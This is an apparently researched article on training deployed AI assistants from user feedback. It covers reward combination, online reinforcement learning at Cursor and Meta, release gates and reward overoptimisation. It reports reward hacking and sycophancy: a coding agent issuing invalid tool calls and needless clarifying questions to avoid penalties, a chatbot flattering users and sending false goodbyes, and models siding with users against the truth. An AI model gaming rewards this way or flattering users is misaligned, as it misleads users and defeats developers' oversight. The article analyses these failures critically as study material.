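- **Protect the worst-off group.** The developer trains a reward model for each group and chooses the answer whose lowest group score is highest. The plain style wins again, 6 to 1. This method needs to know the groups in advance, and a small group with extreme tastes can overrule everyone else.
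- **Personalise the reward.** The reward model also receives information about the user, so each group can get its favourite. This gives the highest average in the table but needs data about each customer.
- **Keep the whole spread of opinion.** The reward model predicts how ratings will vary as well as their average. A wide spread warns the shop to let customers choose, though someone still has to decide what happens when they don't.
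- **Look for a mixture that no rival beats.** In the circular example, using each style a third of the time means that no single style would win a majority against the mixture. This handles circles but ignores strength of feeling, so in the table's example it would still choose the jokes.

For a help assistant, it seems best to personalise the style but keep the facts the same for everyone. The assistant shouldn't tell any customer that opened headphones can be returned just because 51% of customers would like to hear it.

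### Joining several rewards

Even if all customers agreed, the shop would want several things at once: answers that are correct, friendly and brief. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

reward = *w*₁ × correctness + *w*₂ × friendliness + *w*₃ × brevity

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, and friendliness and brevity each have a weight of 0.8. A correct but unfriendly answer scores 1 for correctness, 0.2 for friendliness and 0.3 for brevity, for a weighted total of 1.40. An answer that makes a false promise scores 0, 0.9 and 0.9, and gets a higher total of 1.44. The choice of weights can therefore determine which answer is rewarded more. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew also followed a change in the mix of reward signals.

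Doubling the weight on correctness would fix this example but not the underlying problem. When the assistant can't answer a question correctly, charm and brevity are still the only ways to raise the score, so training will reinforce wrong answers that are charming and brief.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a combined reward going wrong in a small model that answered questions by searching for documents. The reward was a weighted sum of correctness, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated searches and badly formed commands. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run later collapsed, and doubling the maximum answer length didn't prevent another collapse.

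Verma's solution was to pay the secondary rewards only when the answer was correct:

reward = *F* + *F* × σ(*F*) × (secondary rewards)

Here *F* measures how well the answer matches a reference, from 0 to 1. The secondary rewards add nothing when the answer is completely wrong, 31% of their value at *F* = 0.5, and 73% at *F* = 1. This gradual rise gives partly correct answers some credit for good habits.

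The argument for this gate is stronger than the measurements supporting it. Two evaluations of Verma's best agent gave 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger gap than the fall the gate was meant to prevent. In a later comparison, a run without the gate did worse but didn't collapse, so the weighted sum may not have been the only cause of the earlier fall.

The gate has two drawbacks. If the model almost never answers correctly, the secondary rewards almost never apply, so it learns almost nothing from them. The gate also switches off penalties on wrong answers, so an agent that answers wrongly isn't penalized for a dozen pointless searches. Verma recommends always applying penalties for unsafe actions and repetition. The shop would also need to penalize revealing another customer's address, whether or not the rest of the answer is right.

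Such a rule is a hard limit, so charm can't make up for breaking it. Ban, Hsu and colleagues used a milder version for their image generator, which had learned in training to add garbled text and to make images look like photographs when the user had asked for another style. An automated judge looked for these faults and, when it found one, cancelled any positive preference reward for that image. Avoiding the faults earned nothing extra, so the generator didn't have a new score to maximize, as it would with a bonus for fault-free images. The veto produced a win rate of 63.5% over the original generator, compared with 52.6% for the bonus.

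But a generator trained without any fault detection reached 64.2%. The veto reduced the faults without making the images more popular overall.

The same researchers tested other combinations. This table gives the win rates over the original generator according to Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Rewards used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Voters' preferences only | 50.7% |
| Including what the user asked for (faithfulness) only | 36.6% |
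| Both | 58.9% |
| Both, plus a reward for leaving out what the user didn't want | 60.5% |
| The same, with the extra reward only for requests that call for strict adherence | 64.2% |

Combining preferences with faithfulness clearly helped. The benefit of the last step is less certain, because GPT-5.4's judgments of the same kinds of images gave nearly equal results for the last two rows (55.6% and 56.2%). The researchers also ran each combination only once and reported the best of five saved versions, so all these figures are probably somewhat high.

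The final version of this generator scored 69 points higher than the original in Arena's user voting, equivalent to a 60% win rate against it. This is a large gain, but the reward model was trained on Arena votes, so other users might see a smaller one.

### The dispute over normalising

When rewards have different scales, the one that varies most can dominate a weighted sum. If preference scores range from −5 to 5 and faithfulness from 0 to 1, faithfulness hardly matters. Many training methods write several answers to the same question and compare each with the group's average, so an obvious solution is to normalise each reward within the group before adding:

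normalised reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every reward that varies within the group then has the same spread. NVIDIA researchers published a version of this method, called GDPO, in 2026.

Verma found that normalising weakened correctness. This can happen, for example, when the assistant writes four answers and the only correct one needed one extra search, which carries a 0.01-point penalty.

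| | Correctness | Search cost | Plain sum | Sum after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 1.73 − 1.73 = 0 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 + 0.58 = 0 |

After normalisation, the trivial penalty for a search exactly cancels the reward for correctness, so training does not favour the correct answer. Giving correctness a larger weight would fix this case, but the search penalty would still count for far more than it should.

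The image papers recommend normalising rewards before adding them. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, training an image generator on a preference reward alone lowered its faithfulness by 1.1%, and training it on faithfulness alone lowered its preference score by 2.5%. Normalising both rewards and adding them raised faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. These results show that using both rewards helps, but not that normalising was necessary. Ban and colleagues compared normalising directly with a plain weighted sum on 1,000 requests, and normalising won 51.3% of the time, which is too close to 50% to count as a difference.

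In the later image paper, Ban and colleagues also normalise each reward but don't test that step separately in their main comparisons. They calculate the average and standard deviation over a whole batch of different requests, not over the answers to one request. This may matter because, if searches cost much more on some questions than on others, a difference of 0.01 between answers to the same question stays small.

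Verma's evidence against normalising isn't strong either. It comes from four attempts at a method also called GDPO, which Verma developed separately from NVIDIA's. One crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory, and none beat the gated reward. But the gated run also used a technique to keep the model's answers varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalising.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Beauty and faithfulness both matter in an image, so giving the two rewards equal influence is reasonable. A search agent has one main goal, and the other rewards exist to support it. The shop's assistant is more like the search agent, so the shop should keep correctness dominant. It should also check how much each reward changes the total, because the weights alone don't show this.

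### Averaging several judges

The rewards described so far measure different things. A developer can also have several judges or reward models measure the same thing and average their scores, hoping that an answer that fools one won't fool the rest.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out when this helps. In their setting, a model writes *K* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest average score. The kept answer may be good, or the judges may have overrated it, and the more answers the program can choose from, the more likely it is to find one that they overrate. If the errors follow a bell curve or have similarly thin tails, the expected overrating is at most

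√(2*v* ln *K*),

where *v* is the variance of the judges' average error, the quantity behind Kish's formula for panels. (This leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a question, since it can't affect the choice.)If each judge's errors have variance 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit for 32 answers is 2.63 for one judge, 2.08 for four and 1.86 for infinitely many. Four judges with independent errors would bring it down to 1.32. So four judges with different weaknesses can offer more protection than any number of similar ones.

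Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges share, so the shop still needs specialists' labels or a correctness check to find them. Disagreement between the judges reveals only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a very small language model. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for 36.7% of the problems. Using the five judges' average score picked a correct answer for 10.0%, about 3 percentage points better than a typical single judge. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. Averaging reduced overrating more than it improved the choices. Results might differ with a stronger model, since this one rarely answered correctly.

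In *Arena-T2I Hard*, training on the average of four reward models made one image generator worse. It won only 38.2% of comparisons with its original version, while a second generator won 51.0% against its own. Ban and colleagues think all four reward models favoured attractive images over ones that matched the prompt, so combining them strengthened the bias.

### Meta's Love reactions

Han and colleagues studied these methods on Meta's chatbot, using millions of real messages. They first wanted a signal that was common enough, clearly positive or negative, and linked to whether people kept using the product. They compared thumbs-up, thumbs-down and the heart-shaped Love reaction with whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after they started, adjusting for factors such as how many messages users sent on the first day. Love had the strongest positive link, so they chose it even though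 it was rare.

They then trained a reward model on a million answers to predict whether a user would react with Love. Positive examples were rare, so they raised the share of these examples in the training data from 0.1% to 10%. This inflates the predicted probabilities (a typical answer now seems to have a 10% chance of a Love) but shouldn't much affect which answers score higher. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts closely tracked the actual Love rate among users, with a correlation of 0.95.

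The reward model predicted one narrow outcome well, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones and penalized justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced that penalty, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to offset it.

Training used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and Love. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. Love had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so it seems that only the Love model scored answers to Love prompts.

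An A/B test then gave each version at least a million prompts:

| Version | Love weight | Change in Love rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 in one version and 1,280 in the other. The larger gain is convincing. The smaller one has a confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats messages as independent, although one user may send many. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. According to the paper's introduction, the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness.

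The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version began using lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when users weren't leaving, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

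The added farewells explain little of the 28% rise in the Love rate. About 2 in 100 messages gained a "bye", and if each became twice as likely to get a heart, the Love rate would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. Developers can easily spot a repeated "bye", but they have much more trouble judging whether a friendlier answer is also a better one.

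Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was a practical way to limit the problem, and the moderate version showed no repeated goodbyes. They also suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is high, which is similar to Verma's gate. A helpfulness model should penalize a goodbye when the user has just said hello, but not when the user is leaving.

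## Updating and releasing the model

Once the shop has scores it trusts, it can use them to change the assistant. These changes range from adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions to retraining all of its weights.

### From editing a page to retraining the weights

The smallest change doesn't alter the model's weights. If the low-scoring answers are mostly about opened headphones, an employee can add the missing policy page and can also add a line to the prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. The new line takes effect at once, and deleting it undoes the change.

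Software can do some of this editing. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), an agent wrote a short rule after each conversation ("when this happens, do that") and stored it in a searchable memory. The agent attempted 97 simulated banking requests four times each. With Mistral Large as the model, its success rate was 1.6 times the baseline when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times the baseline when it also received the correct steps after a failure. Because the requests were repeated, remembering the answer was enough, so the gain on new requests would probably be smaller. The researchers' company makes the memory system.

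The shop can also use scores to choose between models, either by changing supplier or by sending hard questions to a more expensive model. This requires a test that resembles its own work. Cursor built one after public benchmark scores stopped matching developers' reactions, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each test task pairs a real request with a real solution.

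The simplest way to change the weights is to fine-tune on the answers that scored best. At Meta, Nie and colleagues did this with rejection sampling. They had models write several replies to a real message, scored them with a reward model and kept the best one if it passed a threshold. Fine-tuning without this selection can make a model worse. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports that when a small model, Qwen3-4B, was fine-tuned on unselected ChatGPT answers from logged conversations, its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. AlpacaEval uses an automated judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. Some of the logged answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

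Good examples don't show a model what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on both the preferred and the rejected answer. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the assistant itself, with no separate reward model. An answer's score depends on how much likelier training has made it:

score = *β* × log [P(answer | new weights) / P(answer | old weights)]

Suppose *β* is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer about 7 times more likely and the rejected one 20 times less likely. The natural logarithms of these changes are about 2 and −3, so the scores are 0.2 and −0.3, and the formula gives the preferred answer a 62% chance of winning. Training raises that chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so training can make both answers less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers nobody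 has judged. Nie and colleagues use DPO only as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems.

Reinforcement learning is usually the most demanding method, because the model has to write new answers during training and each one has to be scored. One common version, called GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If one of four answers about the headphones is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the correct answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behaviour, since a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

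A heavier method isn't always a better one. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, gave a small Gemma model a long series of office tasks and another of AI research tasks. After each task, a simulated user gave one score and one written comment. The table shows the average gain over an unchanged copy of the model, in points out of 100:

| What the system learned from | Research tasks | Office tasks |
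|---|---|---|
| Stored examples of its past successes | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Written skills based on the feedback | −1.1 | −6.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on the attempt the user saw | +5.6 | −0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on seven extra attempts | +10.7 | +4.5 |

For the last row, the model repeated each task in copies of the original files, and the original model graded these attempts against a rubric based on the user's feedback. The grades were too high, but this did little harm because GRPO compares the attempts only with one another, so raising all seven grades equally has no effect. The weak results for written skills may not hold for larger models, since Tan and colleagues found that small models often failed to read the stored skills or follow them.

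### Why fresh data matters

Reinforcement learning works best with on-policy data, meaning outputs from the same version of the model that the developer is training. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, shows why. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

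0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

The training procedure decides which way to adjust the weights by multiplying each suggestion's reward by the change in weights that would make that suggestion more likely, then averaging the results. This average gives the right direction only if the suggestions come from the current model. Older suggestions include too many mistakes that the model has stopped making and too few that it has started making. Reweighting the older suggestions can correct this, but a few examples can then dominate the result. For example, if the old model gave an answer 1% of the time and the new one gives it 20% of the time, each old example of that answer has to count 20 times.

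Cursor therefore released new versions of Tab throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect data from it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

Nie and colleagues tested the effect of fresh data directly by training two copies of a chat model, one on recent conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent conversations produced 10.6% more engagement per active user. Both copies wrote their own replies during training, and only the conversations they were replying to differed. Some of the gain may therefore have come from more current topics rather than a closer match between the data and the model.

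Reward models go out of date too. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on the last batch from its training period, but only 56% to 58% on batches from the next three months. When the annotators themselves chatted with the characters, its accuracy on the later batches was about 50%, no better than guessing.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

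In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Software turns these responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of automated tests, including Cursor's own benchmark.
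5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it.

The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. The rewards are so noisy that small batches show no progress, so each cycle uses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from user interactions. The shop couldn't copy this, because in five hours it collects about 2,000 answers and fewer than 40 ratings.

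In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting levels. If the 2.28% is a relative increase and 80% of edits had stayed before, about 82% would stay now. The shorter wait could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

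Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to misuse the tool calls it makes to do things like read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training discouraged failures with valid calls but not invalid calls, so the share of invalid calls could grow. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as bad examples.

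In the other exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, even when the request was clear enough. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. For example, if a surviving edit scores 1 and a rejected one scores −1, an edit with a 40% chance of surviving scores −0.2 on average, while a question scores 0. Without a fix, this would have sharply reduced the number of edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the editing rate stabilised.

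Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object if it isn't. In simulated training, they say, a model that cheats gets a higher score.

Cursor's own examples give this little support. Cursor credits monitoring, not complaints, with catching the needless questions, and doesn't say how it found the broken calls. Broken calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was throwing those examples away, so the annoyance couldn't affect the reward. Cheating can also be detected in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes how monitoring tools caught a model recovering deleted code from leftover files in simulated tasks.

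The metrics can also improve while the product gets worse. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 800 lead to safe edits, 90% of which survive, and 200 lead to risky edits, half of which survive. In total, 820 edits survive, or 82%. If the agent asks a question instead of making each risky edit, the survival rate rises to 90%, but users get 100 fewer useful edits. Live users probably make cheating harder when they can see the failure and their reaction affects the reward. They are little help against code that runs but has a security hole.

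### Meta's 15 versions

Meta's CharacterFlywheel runs much more slowly. From January 2024 to April 2025, Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. The public launch came after the seventh version.

For each version, the team sampled recent conversations, removed near-duplicates and limited each character to at most 3% of the data. It then updated the chat model using rejection sampling, a small amount of DPO and reinforcement learning. The reward came mainly from annotators' choices of the more engaging reply.

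The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would press thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, and some were easy to exploit. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions, the reverse of Composer's problem. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the model rewarded flattery. The team therefore used these predictions only to help select replies for fine-tuning, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

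Seven of the eight public versions did better than the version before it in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them) came from different versions.

The exception was version 12, which raised breadth by just 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the chat model had learned to write replies that the reward model overrated. On users' conversations, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions did better, but a single failure can't show exactly where the limit should be.

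Version 12 also used far too many emojis, but that can't be the whole explanation, because version 11 had a similar spike and increased depth by 18.2%. Removing emojis from the reward model's input didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

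The focus on engagement seems to have weakened some of the model's other abilities. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics and 66.6% on a programming test, while Meta's own Llama 3 70B scored 68.0% and 86.0%. This may not matter for an entertaining character, but a help assistant that calculates refunds would need to keep those abilities.

The A/B tests are good evidence that the new versions made people chat more during the test week, but they don't show whether people were better off. Someone might talk to a character longer because it is funny, because it makes them feel less lonely or because it keeps them from going to bed. Nie and colleagues report no measure that could distinguish these cases, such as users' later satisfaction, loneliness or sleep. Detecting slow effects would also require a long-term holdout, a group of users who stay on an old version for months.

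Depth is hard to interpret even as a measure of use, because it leaves out people who didn't engage at all. If 100 people send ten messages each, and a new version attracts ten more people who send two each, the average falls from 10 messages to 9.3, although nobody is using the product less.

### Learning from the words of a reply

Cursor and Meta turn a user's reaction into a number, which loses most of what the user said. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (March 2026) describes a method that keeps more of it. The method scores each word of an answer by how much the user's reply changes that word's probability, and training moves the model towards what it would have written given the reply. This method, called self-distillation, needs neither a reward model nor a second answer because the model acts as its own teacher.

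Unrelated replies do little harm. If a user receives a draft email and then asks for the product of two numbers, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing. This is the right result because the user's message isn't feedback on the email.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a set of hard questions, mostly mathematics and coding, rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. With randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7%, and the score on hard questions fell to 13.4%. The answers in the conversations came from models other than Qwen3-8B, so off-policy data can be useful, at least with this method.

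The main weakness is that the user may be wrong. If a customer writes "but my friend returned hers", a suggestible model will assign a lower probability to its correct answer, and training will then make the model less likely to give that answer. The paper warns that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate judge that reads the reply to each answer and scores the answer +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a short hint, such as "check the file first". The model learns from the scores through reinforcement learning and from the hints through self-distillation. Hints are available less often than scores but carry more detail. Like the *CLaaS* system (2026), OpenClaw-RL loads the new weights into the running service.

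A bad hint can pull the model towards strange wording. To prevent this, the program compares several hints and picks the one that changes the model's most likely words the least. It also limits how much a hint can change any word's score. With a larger model, picking hints at random instead raised the number of sessions needed to satisfy users from about 12 to 16.

In the main test, three simulated users shared one model. It took an average of 10.3 sessions to learn their preferences from votes and hints together, 14.1 from votes alone and 29.7 from hints alone. Two memory tools that left the weights unchanged took about 15. When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, so for a single user, retraining the weights was no faster than using the memory tools.

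The preferences, such as avoiding bold text or including phrases like "well done!", were also unusually easy to detect. One simulated user was a student who wanted AI-written homework that didn't look AI-written. The system learned that preference too, because it had no way to check whether a preference was worth satisfying.

Developers can also write the hints themselves. When Composer 2.5 called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards the probabilities it produced with the list present. This corrected the mistake without judging the hundreds of other steps in the task.

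### The release gate

A new version can score higher in training and still be worse, so a careful developer tests it in stages.

**Offline tests** come first because they put no users at risk. The shop can use a fixed set of questions that includes ordinary requests, past failures and requests the assistant should refuse. These questions must stay out of the training data. Nie and colleagues also checked new versions with a second type of reward model that wasn't used in the reinforcement learning, since a model can learn to score well on one reward model without scoring well on another.

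**Expert trials** can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they help only if the experts' concerns can stop a release. OpenAI's April 2025 update passed the other tests, but some testers had doubts about it. OpenAI later said that behavioural problems would block future launches, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

A small A/B test shows how real users respond to an updated model. Jain reports that live experiments at Cursor catch declines in quality that offline tests miss, when code looks correct to a grader but works less well for the developer.

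**A staged rollout** then increases the new version's share of traffic, perhaps from 1% to 10% and then to everyone. This limits the harm from a bad version but makes rare faults harder to find. Suppose one answer in 10,000 reveals another customer's address. At 1% of the shop's traffic, the new version gives 100 answers a day, so the fault has about a 1% chance of appearing that day, compared with 63% at full traffic. The shop should therefore test for rare but serious faults deliberately rather than rely on the rollout to find them.

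**Rollback** means returning to the previous version. Keeping the old weights isn't enough if the prompt, policy pages or stored memories have since changed, because the old model may not work properly with the changes. The shop also needs to mark the conversations from the faulty version, or they may end up in the next round of training.

Live training leaves little time for testing each version. Cursor can release more than 30 versions in the week that Meta spends testing one. If each version were 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, a single test would be unlikely to detect the drop, but the total decline after 30 releases would be 3 points. The developer can catch this by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the one just before it.

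### Should a deployed model keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argued for constant learning at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They point out that a deployed model causes some of the changes it has to handle, as when a ride-hailing system moves drivers around a city, and that it also encounters situations nobody foresaw. If a model is retrained only occasionally, its performance gets worse until somebody notices, improves after the update and then falls again. A model that never stops learning could avoid these declines. The researchers allow exceptions, such as a draughts program that has already solved the game.

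Freezing a version of the model lets a team test it thoroughly, trace complaints to it and return to it if its replacement fails. Tablan and colleagues add that every change to the weights calls for a new round of safety tests and may erase some of what the model had learned. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed model isn't safe either, because it will degrade as the world changes unless people step in.

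That is true of a model that has memorised last year's return policy. But the shop can fix this problem by editing the policy page, without changing the weights.

Their argument also applies only where feedback exists and can be trusted, which is the main point in dispute. They count clicks, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback. These reliably record what people did, but not whether the system helped them. Composer's needless questions and the repeated goodbyes from Meta's chatbot both came from training on real user behaviour. Even when the feedback is good, constant learning does not guarantee improvement. In the office tasks that Tan and colleagues used, ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged.

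The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cursor's system is a rapid series of fixed versions, each of which passes automated tests before release. Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining can count as continual learning, and object mainly to people deciding when it happens. That human decision seems worth keeping for a system that makes promises to customers.

Live training is easiest to justify for a product like Cursor Tab, which handles 400 million requests a day and whose users can ignore a bad suggestion. The shop gets 10,000 questions a day from customers who usually can't tell when an answer is wrong. It would do better to correct its policy pages daily and change the model's weights only when it has time to test the result.

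## How models learn to win approval instead of doing the task

Cursor's coding agent learned to ask needless questions, and Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often. Both are cases of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the developers wanted it to measure. Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their own interests, often starts the same way. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, whatever the reason for the rating, so a model can learn these behaviors without planning to deceive anyone.

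### Why quality can fall while the score rises

Early in training, better answers usually get higher scores, so raising the score also improves the answers. Once the model has made the easy improvements, more and more of the top-scoring answers are ones the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the people, and its scores counted as true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices and used them for best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality followed the curve

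true quality = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *d* measures how far the kept answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The number *α* describes how fast quality rises at first, and *β* describes how fast the reward model's errors cancel the gain. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance.

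Suppose *α* is 1, *β* is 0.25 and the small reward model's score simply equals *d*:

| Answers to choose from | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives about the same quality as choosing from four, although the score is four times as high, so a developer who watches only the score would think the answers kept improving.

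Gao and colleagues found the formula by trial and error using values of *n* up to 1,000, but it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the same formula with log *d* in place of the *d* inside the brackets.

Ordinary random errors would only slow the improvement. If the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be 1 point better than average, so higher scores would still mean better answers. Quality falls only if the reward model makes more systematic errors on unusual answers. For example, the shop's evaluators may have preferred answers with a short apology, so the reward model learned to score apologies highly. Training could then produce answers with five apologies and no return policy, and no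 evaluator has rated answers like that.

More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the best possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* is larger than log *M*, further optimisation can't help without more comparisons. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. The peaks they measured with real language models fitted this pattern closely, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. A large reward model again stood in for people, so neither study shows where the peak lies with human raters.

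Other precautions also have limits. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behaviour worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve quality at any given distance from that behaviour, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline with DPO, which has no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

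### Why ratings are easy to exploit

The errors in user ratings are far from random. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give four reasons why a model can earn good ratings with bad answers:

- People like answers that agree with them. A customer who thinks the shop owes her a refund will probably prefer "you're right" to a correct no.
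- Users rate an answer before they know its consequences. A false promise of a refund earns a thumbs-up today, and the complaint arrives two weeks later.
- Users can't see everything the system did. If the assistant reports a refund that it failed to enter, the customer has no reason to object yet.
- Some users reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

Paid evaluators are harder to exploit than users in one respect. A model normally has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share. But a user's messages often reveal what she hopes to hear.

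### People prefer answers that take their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, tested how often models side with users and how this affects people. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, three kinds of message:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong
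- 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document

An automated judge decided whether each answer explicitly approved of the user's action. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. This seems to be the average of three gaps in percentage points: 48 for the advice requests, 51 for the Reddit posts and 47 for the harmful actions. It can't be an ordinary relative increase, because the human approval rate for the Reddit posts was zero. (The researchers had chosen posts on which the forum blamed the writer.)

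The rates also leave out answers that took no clear position. For a typical model, only 885 of the answers to the 3,027 advice requests counted. The models therefore approved of less than the rates alone suggest, but when they took a position, they sided with the user far more often than people did.

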